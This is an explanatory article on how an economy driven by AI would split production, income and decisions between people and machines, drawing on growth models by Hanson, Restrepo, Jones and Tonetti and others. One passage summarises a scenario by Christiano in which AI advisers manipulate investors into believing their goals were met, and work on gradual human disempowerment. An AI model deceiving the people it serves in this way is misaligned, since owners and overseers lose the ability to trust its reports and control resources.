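# When AI rather than human thinking drives the economy: value, influence and power

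## What it means for AI to drive the economy and its direction

An AI-driven economy is one in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems, alone or together with people, produce most of the economic value and make most of the consequential choices about resources, while people are still alive. No economy has worked this way so far. Computer scientists, economists and essayists have described versions of it since the early 1990s, but they often mean different things, because "driving" an economy can mean doing its work, receiving its income or choosing what it does. A group can do one of these without the others. For example, retired shareholders receive income from other people's work, and fund managers decide how to invest money that belongs to their clients.

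### Three shares and a worked example

Three quantities distinguish these meanings. The production share is the part of output that comes from a given source, such as human work or AI systems. The income share is the part of total income that a given group receives, regardless of who or what did the work. The decision share is the part of consequential choices about resources that a group makes in practice, not only formally.

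Suppose an economy's output in one year is 100. Firms pay 10 of it as wages, and the other 90 goes to the owners of capital, which means everything productive besides human labour, such as machines, buildings, chips and software. People own 80% of the capital, so they receive 72 from it, or 82 including wages. The remaining 18 goes to capital that no human owns, such as the capital of AI-run companies that hold their own shares. Suppose also that people make the real decisions about only 20 of the 100. AI systems choose the investments, suppliers and purchases for the rest, and the human owners approve whatever the systems propose. The human share is then 10% of production, 82% of income and 20% of decisions.

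So in this example, "AI drives the economy" is true of production and decisions but not of income. It is true of production only if AI systems, and the chips and data centres that run them, account for most of the 90. The 90 is the return on all capital, and a country living off its oil wells could have the same 10 and 90 without any AI.

In present economies the human shares are all high, and they support each other. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the modern economy as mainly people producing things for other people. It reports that in the United States, pay for labour has stayed near 60% of gross domestic product (GDP, the standard measure of a country's output) for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. People can buy things because they have money, which they get mostly by doing useful work. In the worked example, people lose the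 work but keep their buying power, because ownership replaces wages as its source. Much of the dispute is about whether people can lose their share of the work without losing the other shares too.

The decision share is the hardest of the three to observe. It weights choices by the resources they move, so a program's billion-dollar order counts for more than a shopper's choice of lunch, and applying the words "in substance" requires a judgement that no set of accounts contains. Kulveit and colleagues suggest two rough indicators: the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. They also want statisticians to report AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital.

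### Output, labour and capital

Output is the value of everything an economy produces in a period. Economists usually treat it as the joint result of labour and capital, and they explain what each earns by its marginal product, which is the extra output from one more unit of an input when the others stay fixed. An employer gains from hiring as long as another hour of work adds more than it costs. In a competitive market, employers therefore keep hiring until the wage equals the marginal product of labour. Where a few employers dominate, they can pay workers less than their marginal product.

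A common formula, which the economist Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, also relied on, multiplies powers of the two inputs:

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the general level of technology, and a is a number between 0 and 1. The marginal product of labour is (1−a) × Y/L. If each unit of labour earns that amount, total wages are (1−a) × Y, so the labour share, the part of national income that people receive for their work, is 1−a. When a is 0.4, the labour share is 60%. The worked example corresponds to an a of 0.9, which gives a labour share of 10%.

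Wages and the labour share of income can move in opposite directions. If output grew from 100 to 1,000 while the labour share fell from 60% to 10%, total wages would rise from 60 to 100. Workers would be better off, but they would receive a small part of the income instead of most of it.

Estimates of today's labour share depend on what the statistician counts. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson put direct wages at about two-thirds of all income in rich countries. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a new low of 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026 in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. These series differ in coverage and method, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure a fall in the labour share. A fall also wouldn't show that AI was the cause, because anything that raises the return on land, patents or market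 power has the same effect.

### "Post-human" and "hybrid"

Writers on the subject often call such an economy post-human, a word that has had several meanings. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that the "Post-Human era" begins with the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He listed four ways to get there: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user in effect becomes superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Only the first is AI in the ordinary sense. Hanson added brain emulations, also called uploads or "ems". Engineers would scan a particular person's brain and run a model of it on a computer, where it would behave much as the original did. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he describes emulations as one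 of the long-discussed routes to human-level AI.

Here "post-human" describes where value and choices originate, not who is alive. Ten billion people could live in a post-human economy, and human extinction is a separate outcome with its own causes.

The labour share depends on whether emulated minds are counted as people. Suppose that 60 of the 90 in the worked example were wages paid to emulations. The labour share would be 70% if emulations were counted as people and 10% if they were counted as machines. Counting them with the AI systems keeps the human shares tied to biological people, whose position this section is about. This choice does not imply anything about whether emulations are conscious or have rights.

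A hybrid system is a team, firm or agency in which people and AI systems jointly produce or decide. The idea also appears in Vinge, who thought in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, and he proposed decision-support programs that users would guide as much as consult. Most organisations that use AI today are hybrids, and it is not obvious who produced their output.

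### The removal test

One way to find the main source of a result is to compare how much would be lost by removing only the people from the process with how much would be lost by removing only the AI. Suppose a translation office delivers 100 pages a day. The AI system alone would deliver 95 of the same quality, and the translators alone would deliver 20. The office would lose 5 pages without the translators and 80 without the AI, so the AI is the main source of its output, even if every page bears a translator's name.

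Hanson used an early form of this test. He imagined a future with very powerful computers but no human-level AI, in which people work surrounded by artificial aids, and asked what would happen if the amount of human labour fell by a substantial fraction. He answered that output would also fall by a substantial fraction, because the aids could not do nearly as much without a human brain. Human intelligence would therefore still be very productive, and most wealth would still consist of people's ability to work.

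Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article largely explains why the test works well in some cases and badly in others. Tasks in an economy are mostly complements, meaning that doing one better raises the value of doing the others well. Within a single task, however, people and machines may be substitutes, and having both do it can be wasteful. Little is lost by removing a person from a task that a machine does equally well, but removing the only person or machine that can do a task stops everything that depends on it.

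The test cannot divide the credit when both the AI and the people are indispensable. Suppose an AI system designs a drug molecule that no chemist would have found, and physicians then run the trial that shows it to be safe. Removing either the AI or the physicians loses 100% of the result, so the two losses add up to 200%. The test also fails when either side could do the work alone. If a person and a program check the same invoices and catch the same errors, removing either one changes nothing, although removing both would let expensive errors through.

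For a whole economy, it also matters how much labour is removed. Removing part of it can distinguish an economy that runs on human work from one that barely uses it. In the formula above, halving labour reduces output by about 34% when the labour share is 60%, but by only about 7% when the share is 10%. Removing all labour reduces output to zero whatever the share is, so it cannot distinguish the two economies. Hanson asked about a substantial fraction of human labour rather than all of it, which is the better question for this purpose.

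The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides credit by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could join. It would credit the AI with 87.5 of the translation office's 100 pages and the translators with 12.5, and it would split credit for the drug evenly. This is a reasonable convention for sharing a result, but it does not reveal any further fact about who really made the drug.

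The loss from removing AI also depends on how much time people have to adjust. A firm that switched off its AI tomorrow might lose nearly everything because it had let its trained staff go, but it might lose much less if it first had five years to rehire. A large loss can therefore mean that people cannot do what the AI does, or only that they are no longer ready to do it.

Replacing a person shows more about who makes a decision than removing them does. If the law requires a human director to sign every investment, removing the director stops the investments, which makes the director look indispensable. But if the same investments go through under a new director with quite different aims, the choice was being made elsewhere. The owners in the worked example fail this replacement version of the test for 80 of the 100, so their decision share is 20.

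### How the idea developed

The early texts were mostly about production. Vinge expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs, leaving truly productive work to a steadily smaller elite, and he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He did not work out who would own the machines, but he described a range of fates for humans, including physical extinction. In the kindest, unaltered people would be treated benignly, perhaps with "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Such people might have a very large income share, but their decision share would only be apparent.

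Hanson's 1994 essay works out the economics using the example of an emulated contract lawyer who agrees to be copied as long as the copy can expect to earn enough for a life worth living. A few such lawyers are enough to push pay in the trade down to the lowest amount any of them will accept, because each can keep making copies until pay reaches that level. Ordinary people's wages also fall, while total wealth rises. Hanson concluded that people with diversified savings could stop working and keep getting richer, and that their descendants would form "a rich but marginalized lineage".

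By the time of the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson was describing a different outcome for each of the three shares, although he did not label them. Human labour would no longer earn most income. Owners of land and of machine-related businesses would see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy. Fast machine minds would hold key positions of authority, and slow human committees and regulators would have little influence. He returned to the scenario in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. A critic at Econlib (2016) focused on the book's humans, who hold most of the wealth and contribute nothing, calling them "true rentiers", vastly outnumbered by the minds that do the work. The critic thought this would invite violence. Hanson had argued since 1994 that groups who trade and live together seldom turn on each other, and that segregation makes revolt likely.

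The same book prompted a blog post, *Ascended Economy?*, in which the essayist Scott Alexander (2016) shifts the question from who does the work to what the work is for. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the human race, its workers are supporting families, its chief executive wants a yacht, its shareholders are saving for retirement, and its customer is a parent driving a child to soccer practice. An algorithm replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers, another algorithm replaces the chief executive, and an automated fund replaces the shareholders. Finally the customer is replaced too, and the batteries power trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Each of the early replacements makes sense for a profit-seeking firm. In effect, Alexander applies the removal test, and production continues after every human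 purpose has been removed from it.

Alexander then argued against his own picture. Nobody has a reason to finance a closed loop of companies that serves no one, though one can imagine a steel company that sells only to a maker of mining robots and takes payment in mining robots. The first companies must sell to people, and later ones must sell to companies that sell to people. People also remain "stockholders of last resort", because somebody had to put up the original money. An artificial agent with goals of its own would have only as much power as its money gave it. He conceded that a long chain of companies, each slightly misaligned with the one before, could end up far from what anybody wanted. He also doubted that the real future would look like any of this, because he expected superintelligence to arrive before such an economy could form.

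That defence treats power as proportional to wealth, which would put the human decision share in the worked example close to the income share of 82. In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) gives a reason why it might be 20. He contrasts "increasing my wealth on paper" with increasing effective control over resources. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that can be measured, and wealth on paper is much easier to measure than control. In his scenario, investors would keep owning shares in increasingly profitable companies and would sometimes try to use the profits to change the world. Eventually their advisers would manipulate them into believing they had succeeded. People really would get richer for a while, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

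Christiano described this as what happens if researchers fail at intent alignment, which means building AI systems that try to do what their users want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if each AI system follows its instructions, because the problem is how institutions come to treat people they no longer need.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people for two reasons. The explicit reason is that people vote, buy, boycott, strike and donate, and institutions respond. The implicit reason is that institutions need people. Firms need workers, states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs people to staff the police, so all of them have had to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. They think the implicit reason may well be the more important one, and that AI removes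 it by supplying the labour and thought that institutions used to get from people. People's explicit influence then weakens too, because a strike has no force against an employer with a machine workforce, and households without wages have less to spend. Losing influence in one area also weakens it in others. For example, a company that needs no workers can still use its profits to influence legislation. The worked example, with people at 82 of income and 20 of decisions, is close to what the paper calls relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose their influence. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs.

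The link between the two reasons is the weak point. A pensioner's vote counts as much as a worker's, and a dollar of dividends buys as much as a dollar of wages, so votes and purchases do not obviously need human work behind them. The thesis holds only if votes and purchases have kept their influence because the institutions they influence also depended on the people who vote and buy. This dependence is hard to test because nobody has ever seen its absence, which Kulveit and colleagues remark also makes it hard to recognise.

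## How machine work comes to produce most of the value

In the formula Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a), the labour share is always 1−a, however many machines the economy builds. The formula can describe an economy in which machines produce most of the value, but it cannot explain how an economy gets there. Economists use a more flexible version for that purpose, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, which Autor and Kausik (2026) apply to twelve industrialised countries in *Resolving the automation paradox*:

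Y = A × (a × K^r + (1−a) × L^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

The new symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can take the place of labour. When σ is 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is infinite, the same number of machines can always replace a worker. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the simpler one above.

### A hundredfold increase in capital

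Suppose the labour share starts at 60%, and capital then grows 100-fold while technology and the number of workers stay the same. The new labour share depends only on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour.

| σ | Output | Labour share | Wage | Total income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 99% | 2.7 times | 0.03 times |
| 1 | 6.3 times | 60% | 6.3 times | 6.3 times |
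| 2 | 21 times | 13% | 4.6 times | 46 times |
| Infinite | 41 times | 1.5% | unchanged | 100 times |

When σ is 0.5, there are far too few workers to make use of the new machines. An extra machine adds almost nothing to output while an extra worker adds a lot, so the owners' total income falls by 97% even though they own 100 times as many machines. When σ is 2, machines stay useful as their number grows. Output becomes much larger, and most of it goes to the owners. Two inputs are called gross complements when σ is below 1, meaning that adding more of one lowers its share of income, and gross substitutes when σ is above 1, meaning that adding more of one raises its share.

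Wages rise about 4.6-fold in the third row even though the labour share collapses. Autor and Kausik estimate that a falling labour share accounted for about 16% of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019. But wages can fall if production also needs something that is not growing. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI competing with labour while both depend on a given stock of physical capital. More AI lowers the labour share when σ between AI and labour is above 1, but it lowers wages only when σ is above a higher threshold, which would be 3 if physical capital received a third of income. In that case, with σ between 1 and 3, workers would earn more but receive a smaller share of income.

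### Why machines have complemented labour so far

The economist Thomas Piketty argues that capital and labour have been gross substitutes for centuries, so income tends to concentrate among the owners of capital. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. They cite Knoblach and colleagues' review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Capital's share of income in developed countries has also mostly stayed between 20% and 40% even as those economies accumulated far more capital, and countries with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares.

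Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which also suggests that labour was the scarce input. In an economy with 100 workers and 1,000 equivalent robots, they would have more reason to improve the robots, because making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient.

Autor and Kausik estimate σ at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other eleven countries together, though the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out 1. At 0.92, the hundredfold increase in capital would raise the labour share only from 60% to about 69%. The evidence therefore suggests that capital and labour are complements, but the size of the effect on the labour share is uncertain.

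These estimates describe machines that could do only some of the work. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model separately two relationships that a single σ combines. Tasks complement each other, with an elasticity of only 0.3 between them, while within any one task machines and people are perfect substitutes. Hanson had drawn the same distinction in words. In the model, firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people. As firms automate more tasks, the overall relationship between capital and labour changes, even if the elasticity between tasks stays the same.

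Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The figure is rough, because they measured the pace of automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, and it drops to 57% under a different assumption about σ. Still, it fits a history in which machines kept taking over tasks and people moved to the ones that were left.

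Full automation would leave people no such tasks to move to. Trammell and Patel define it as a situation where capital is abundant and machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, and even earn high wages, but production would no longer depend on them. Past estimates of σ cannot show whether this will happen, because no economy in the data had such machines.

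### Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what would follow if it did. The paper models artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work if given enough compute. Compute is computing capacity, measured in operations per second, and the chips and data centres that supply it. A society could therefore know how to automate everything and still have too few chips to do it.

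The total amount of any kind of work is the sum of what people and computers do:

X = L + Q/c

L is the number of people doing the work, Q is the compute assigned to it, and c is the compute needed to match one person. For physical work, Q also includes the energy used by the computers and the machines they control. If c is infinite, no computer can do the work. Restrepo assumes that c eventually becomes finite for every kind of work and that total compute grows without limit.

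Restrepo divides work into two types. Bottleneck work is work the economy needs to keep growing. If its quantity stays fixed while everything else expands, its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, science and national security. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows, without becoming ever more expensive. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, design and judicial work as examples, and adds that academic economics may also be one.

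Firms eventually automate all bottleneck work, in the sense that computers do at least part of it. If firms left one bottleneck entirely to people, the price of that work would climb as the rest of the economy grew, because the number of people is limited. The cost of doing the same work with compute is finite, so the price of human work would eventually exceed it and firms would switch. This reasoning does not apply to supplementary work, whose price may never get high enough to justify the compute.

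A small example shows what happens to output and wages. An economy has 100 workers and two kinds of work, designing and assembling. Output is the square root of the amount of designing times the amount of assembling, so both are bottlenecks.

- With no computers, 50 people do each job. Output is 50 and the wage is 0.5.
- Computers then learn to design, needing 1 unit of compute to match a person, and the economy has 9,000 units. Everyone moves to assembling. Output is √(9,000 × 100), or about 949. Workers receive half of it, so the wage is about 4.7.
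- Finally computers learn to assemble, needing 10 units to match a person. The 100 workers are now worth as much as 1,000 extra units of compute, so the economy has the equivalent of 10,000 units and uses half for each job. Output is about 1,581. The wage is about 1.6, and the labour share is 10%.

In the second stage, compute and labour multiply each other, so more computers make every worker more valuable. In the third stage, their contributions are added together, so a worker contributes as much as 10 units of compute, however much compute there is. If compute grew from 9,000 to 99,000 units, output would rise tenfold to about 15,800, the wage would still be about 1.6, and the labour share would fall to 1%.

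Restrepo proves this pattern is general. The wage stays above zero because a person's work frees compute for other uses, and compute always has a cost. It cannot exceed the cost of the compute that would replace the person, because an employer would then use the compute instead. People in supplementary work that firms never automate earn less than this limit, and firms leave the work to them because so many people are available to do it cheaply. Since total wages have a ceiling while output grows with compute, the labour share tends to zero.

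Growth is faster still if compute can also do science. If compute grows by 20% a year and technology stands still, output also grows by 20%. If AI also does research that improves technology, growth might reach 30%, depending on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Output does not explode to infinity in Restrepo's model, because that would require compute itself to explode.

### Are workers better off?

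Restrepo concludes that workers as a group earn at least as much with AGI as they did before any automation. In his proof, a small, representative group of workers could move to a zone without AGI and produce as much as they did before automation. If that were more than they currently earn, moving them would raise the economy's output. But a competitive economy already arranges production efficiently, so current wages must be at least as high as the old ones. In the example, the wage rises from 0.5 to 1.6.

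Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, that the relevant starting point is today's economy, which is already partly automated. In the example, workers gain a great deal when computers learn to design, but their wage then falls by two-thirds, from 4.7 to 1.6, when computers learn to assemble. Both claims are correct, but someone deciding whether to welcome the last step would care about that fall.

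The size of the fall depends on what holds automation back. If the assembling software had existed from the start, firms would have begun using it when compute reached 1,000 units. The wage would have climbed gradually to 1.6 and stayed there. Wages drop sharply only if the software arrives late, after scarcity has pushed them above their long-run level. Restrepo expects a real transition to combine the two patterns. Some workers would then earn large temporary premiums while others suffered sudden losses.

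The proof also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production needs land, people in the zone without AGI must outbid data centres and solar farms for it, and may not be able to. Restrepo accepts this, but replies that the total of wages and land rents would still rise. That would help only workers who own land.

### How much compute it would take

Restrepo also derives an upper limit on the labour share once computers can do all bottleneck work. The limit is the compute needed to match every worker, divided by the sum of that amount and the compute that machines have. Restrepo uses estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain, and 10^21 for all the world's computers. On these figures, the world's computers have only as much compute as about 1,000 to 100,000 human brains.

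Eight billion people would account for 8 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^27 operations per second. The limit on the labour share falls to 50% when machines have the same amount, so compute would have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million. Reaching 10% would take nine times that much compute. Later in the chapter, Restrepo puts the low end of the brain estimate at 10^15, which would reduce the 80,000 to 8,000. All of these figures assume that doing a person's job takes as much compute as the brain uses, which nobody has established. And since this is only an upper limit, the actual labour share could fall well below it much sooner.

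The figure of 10^21 is also out of date, because it comes from an estimate by the research group AI Impacts of the graphics and AI chips that existed in early 2023. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites a finding by Epoch AI that the cumulative compute devoted to frontier AI models doubles every six months. If all computing capacity had grown that fast since early 2023, it would have been about 180 times larger by the end of 2026 and would still need to grow roughly 440-fold to 44,000-fold. Total capacity has probably grown more slowly than that, because AI developers have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips.

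The time needed depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. If the world's computing capacity doubles every six months, it grows 80,000-fold in about 8 years and 8 million-fold in about 11.5. At the pace of 1980 to 2007, when it grew a thousandfold according to Restrepo's figures, the same increases would take about 44 and 62 years.

Better algorithms reduce the required growth by lowering c, the compute needed to replace a worker. Thompson and colleagues report that improvements in algorithms between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models. If c fell by the same factor, the required growth would drop from 80,000-fold to about 4-fold, and from 8 million-fold to about 360-fold. But gains in training language models may not carry over to running a system that does a nurse's or an electrician's job. If c fell equally for all work,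 wages would not change, because the compute needed to replace each worker would fall by the same factor as the productivity of each unit of compute rose. Output would still grow, so the labour share would shrink.

Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Annual gains in the performance of ordinary processors fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. Graphics chips kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Once chips and algorithms stop improving, doubling the compute doubles the cost. Automation may also be possible long before it is worth paying for. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of computer vision which found that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

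Another of their examples is now out of date. In October 2025 they suggested that AI might need many orders of magnitude more compute to surpass people on tasks like those in ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules. At the time, the best AI system scored 16% and people averaged 62%. Later AI systems have scored well above that human average. These results show how quickly a particular gap in ability can close, though they don't refute the point about compute.

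Automation also requires money for chips. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that workers' savings finance part of today's investment, so automation that cuts wages can reduce its own funding. Suppose further automation requires investment of 20 a year. Machine owners receive 40 and save 40%, or 16, while workers receive 60 and save 10%, or 6. The owners' savings fall short of 20, so the investment still depends on workers. Once the owners' income exceeds 50, their savings alone cover the 20, and automation can continue without savings from wages. Edhan and Hellman call this point breakaway. Breakaway depends on who receives income as well as on total output, so a step in automation can bring it closer even if output falls slightly.

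### Tasks that machines cannot do

Restrepo's result depends on c becoming finite for all bottleneck work. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) stresses what happens while machines still cannot do some of that work. Jones calls such tasks weak links because they limit output even when other tasks improve greatly. A desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than one from the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide what to compute.

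Jones and Tonetti put numbers on this. If machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is now the elasticity between tasks. Software makes up about 2% of US output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2% if σ were 0.5, and by less than 1% with their preferred value of 0.3. They assume that cognitive work accounts for a third of output. Automating all of it with infinite productivity would then raise output by about 19% (their draft rounds this to 18%). These results are sensitive to σ. If it were 0.75, the second gain would be more than 200%.

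An abundant input can therefore do a huge amount of work and still produce little of the value. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* gives the example of computers, which are everywhere, yet business investment in computer equipment and software peaks at around 4% of GDP. Computation became so cheap that people spend most of their money on other things. If AI followed the same pattern, machines could perform most tasks by number while human work still earned most of the income.

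Jones and Tonetti find three possible long-run outcomes, depending on what happens to the last few human tasks. If machines can eventually do every task, capital's share of income rises to 100%, as in Restrepo's model. If 3% of tasks remain human forever, capital's share falls to zero, because those tasks become the only scarce thing in the economy. If the share of human tasks keeps shrinking towards zero but never reaches it, capital's share of income settles near 37%, close to its present level.

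The timing varies as much as the outcome. When Jones and Tonetti assume that machines keep improving at the pace of American business since 1950, the three paths look the same for about 75 years, and average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth. When they assume the pace of the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks must stay human. Infinite income means that the model stops applying at some point before then. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode even with bottlenecks, as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

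Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes other limits that have little to do with human skill. AI does not create more land or natural resources, and organisations and political systems may adapt slowly. Thompson and colleagues make a similar point about rare earth minerals. Such limits would slow growth but not necessarily protect wages, because the income from a scarce mineral goes to whoever owns the mine.

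Restrepo and Jones both expect firms to automate whatever is worth automating, and both expect the scarce input to earn most of the income. They disagree about whether people will stop being the scarce input, and how soon. Jones's February 2026 slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* illustrate the difference with two occupations. Radiologists do much more than read scans, so automating 75% of their tasks could raise their pay. Self-driving AI could take over all of an Uber driver's tasks, and then the driver's pay would fall.

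### Demand for human-made services

Some tasks may stay human because buyers want a person to do them. Thompson and colleagues use the example of athletes. People watch sport for the human struggle and achievement, so it is hard to say how much compute would be equivalent to an athlete. They also note that people spend more of their income on things like health care, education and entertainment as they get richer, and human contact may matter in these.

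Restrepo replies that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. A patient who prefers a human therapist to an equally good machine would choose differently if the machine were as good as the best therapists in the world, knew the patient perfectly, never got tired and was available at any hour. Few parents would refuse a better treatment for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. The model represents a preference for people as a high c.

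This reply is convincing for services that people buy for their results, such as a cure, but much weaker for sport, where the human effort is itself the product. Thompson and colleagues concede that such cases need not stop growth. The economy can expand indefinitely without more athletes as long as athletes' work does not become ever more valuable. If it did, it would be supplementary work.

The labour share depends on how much of their income people spend on human-made things as they get richer. If buyers always spent 10% of their income on them, the labour share could never fall below 10%, and wages would rise as fast as output. If output instead grew 100-fold while this spending grew 10-fold, the 10% would shrink to 1%, although the performers and carers would be ten times richer. Trammell and Patel make the same point about jobs that seem intrinsically human. Full automation in the economic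 sense can happen while some performers are still human, as long as buyers accept machine-made alternatives readily enough that they do not shift their spending towards the human versions as the machine-made ones become plentiful. There is no evidence yet on how people would spend their money in an economy that rich.

### Comparative advantage

A common argument that human work will survive comes from David Ricardo's theory of trade. Even if one country is better at making everything, both countries gain when each concentrates on what it does relatively well and trades for the rest. Similarly, a lawyer who types faster than any secretary should still hire one, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on legal work. By the same reasoning, people should always have something useful to do, even if machines are better at every task.

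Restrepo agrees that people will have work, but not that whole areas of the economy will be reserved for them. If AI specialised in some bottlenecks and people in others, AI's work would keep growing while people's work stood still and held back the economy. In Ricardo's two-country example, only one country needs to specialise. A very large country can produce both goods and set their relative price, and AI is the large country. In the example with designing and assembling, people do only assembling, where they save the most compute, while computers do both.

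The ability to copy AI weakens the argument further. The lawyer hires a secretary because the lawyer's time is limited. The owner of an AI system can start another copy to do the typing, paying only to run it and losing no legal work. If a copy costs one cent an hour to run, a typist of the same speed cannot charge more than one cent an hour. Comparative advantage still holds, and the typist's wage is still above zero, but hiring and supervising a person would cost an employer more than the wage. Restrepo's model leaves out such costs. It also measures wages in goods, which AI would make cheaper, so a very low money wage might buy more than it would today. Whether it could support a person would depend heavily on the price of things that AI cannot make plentiful, such as land.

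### Income for chips and robots rather than software

If human work stops being scarce, the income must go to something else, though not necessarily to the software that does the thinking. Growiec and colleagues use a production model with two layers. In the inner layer, people and AI software supply instructions. In the outer layer, those instructions combine with physical capital, which includes compute, robots, ordinary machines and buildings. The two are complements, because instructions produce nothing without physical capital to carry them out.

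They then compare three stages of AI. In the first, AI is a tool that needs a human user. In the second, it can do only some essential tasks alone. In both stages, human thought eventually becomes the scarce part of the instructions, so people keep a substantial share of income and the share of AI software tends to zero. In the third, AI can do every essential task. The human and software shares then both tend to zero, and physical capital receives almost all income.

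This is because software can spread almost instantly to all the hardware that can run it. If there are 1,000 robots and a program that can operate any of them, one more copy of the program adds nothing, because no robot is left for it to run, while one more robot can load the program immediately and add a full robot's work. Buyers will therefore pay for another robot but not for another copy. The extra copy is like the machines without workers in the first row of the table, which earned their owners almost nothing.

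This result holds in the long run, and software could earn a great deal before then. Growiec and colleagues expect that its share of income might soar temporarily, until the economy runs short of chips and robots to put it to use. They also assume that each input earns roughly what it contributes. But a company with a monopoly on the best software could charge much more than the value of one extra copy, and they note that AI tends towards natural monopoly because frontier models are expensive to train and cheap to copy. The prediction that chips and robots will take nearly all the income therefore depends on enough competition between AI developers to keep the price of software low.

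## Measuring how much of the economy AI produces

No official statistic measures how much of the economy's output comes from AI. National accounts break output down by industry, type of spending and type of income, and AI has no category of its own. Chips are counted under manufacturing, data centres under construction and equipment, and chatbot subscriptions under information services. When a bank uses AI to check loan applications, statisticians count the result as banking. Income from owning AI is counted in profits, together with income from oil wells, office buildings and patents.

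The labour share can show that people's work earns a smaller share of income, but not whether the difference goes to AI or to other capital. A warehouse and the AI system that manages it both earn capital income, but only the AI system does work that the firm used to need people for. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately, which would distinguish the two.

The new category would need a carefully drawn boundary, because an AI share that counted only software could be close to zero in an economy where machines did everything. This could happen if almost all income went to the owners of chips and robots, as Growiec and colleagues predict.

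### A $100 task that now costs $1

Suppose a bookkeeping firm pays a bookkeeper $100 to reconcile a customer's monthly accounts, and an AI system then does the job for $1. The AI company's recorded output is $1. Competition determines who gets the other $99. If rival firms also use AI, the price falls to about $1 and customers keep the $99. They may spend it in a restaurant, where it counts as the restaurant's output. If the firm has no rivals and still charges $100, it keeps the $99 as profit. The labour share falls, but the national accounts attribute the profit to the bookkeeping firm. In both cases, AI does all the work, but the AI company's recorded sales are 1% of what the work used to cost.

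Statisticians also try to separate changes in price from changes in quantity. If they recognise the $1 job as the same job, they record a 99% fall in price and no fall in output. They cannot do this for many services. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a US Federal Reserve note, points out that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so price cuts can distort the measured quantity.

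Valuing AI's work at the wages it replaced would instead overstate its value. A customer who would order a bookkeeping job once at $100 might order it 500 times at $1. Recorded sales would be $500, while bookkeepers would have charged $50,000 for the same work, which the customer would never have paid. Each of the extra 499 jobs was worth at least $1 to the customer but less than $100. The customer's loss without the AI would therefore be somewhere between $500 and $50,000, and no accounts contain the information needed to calculate it.

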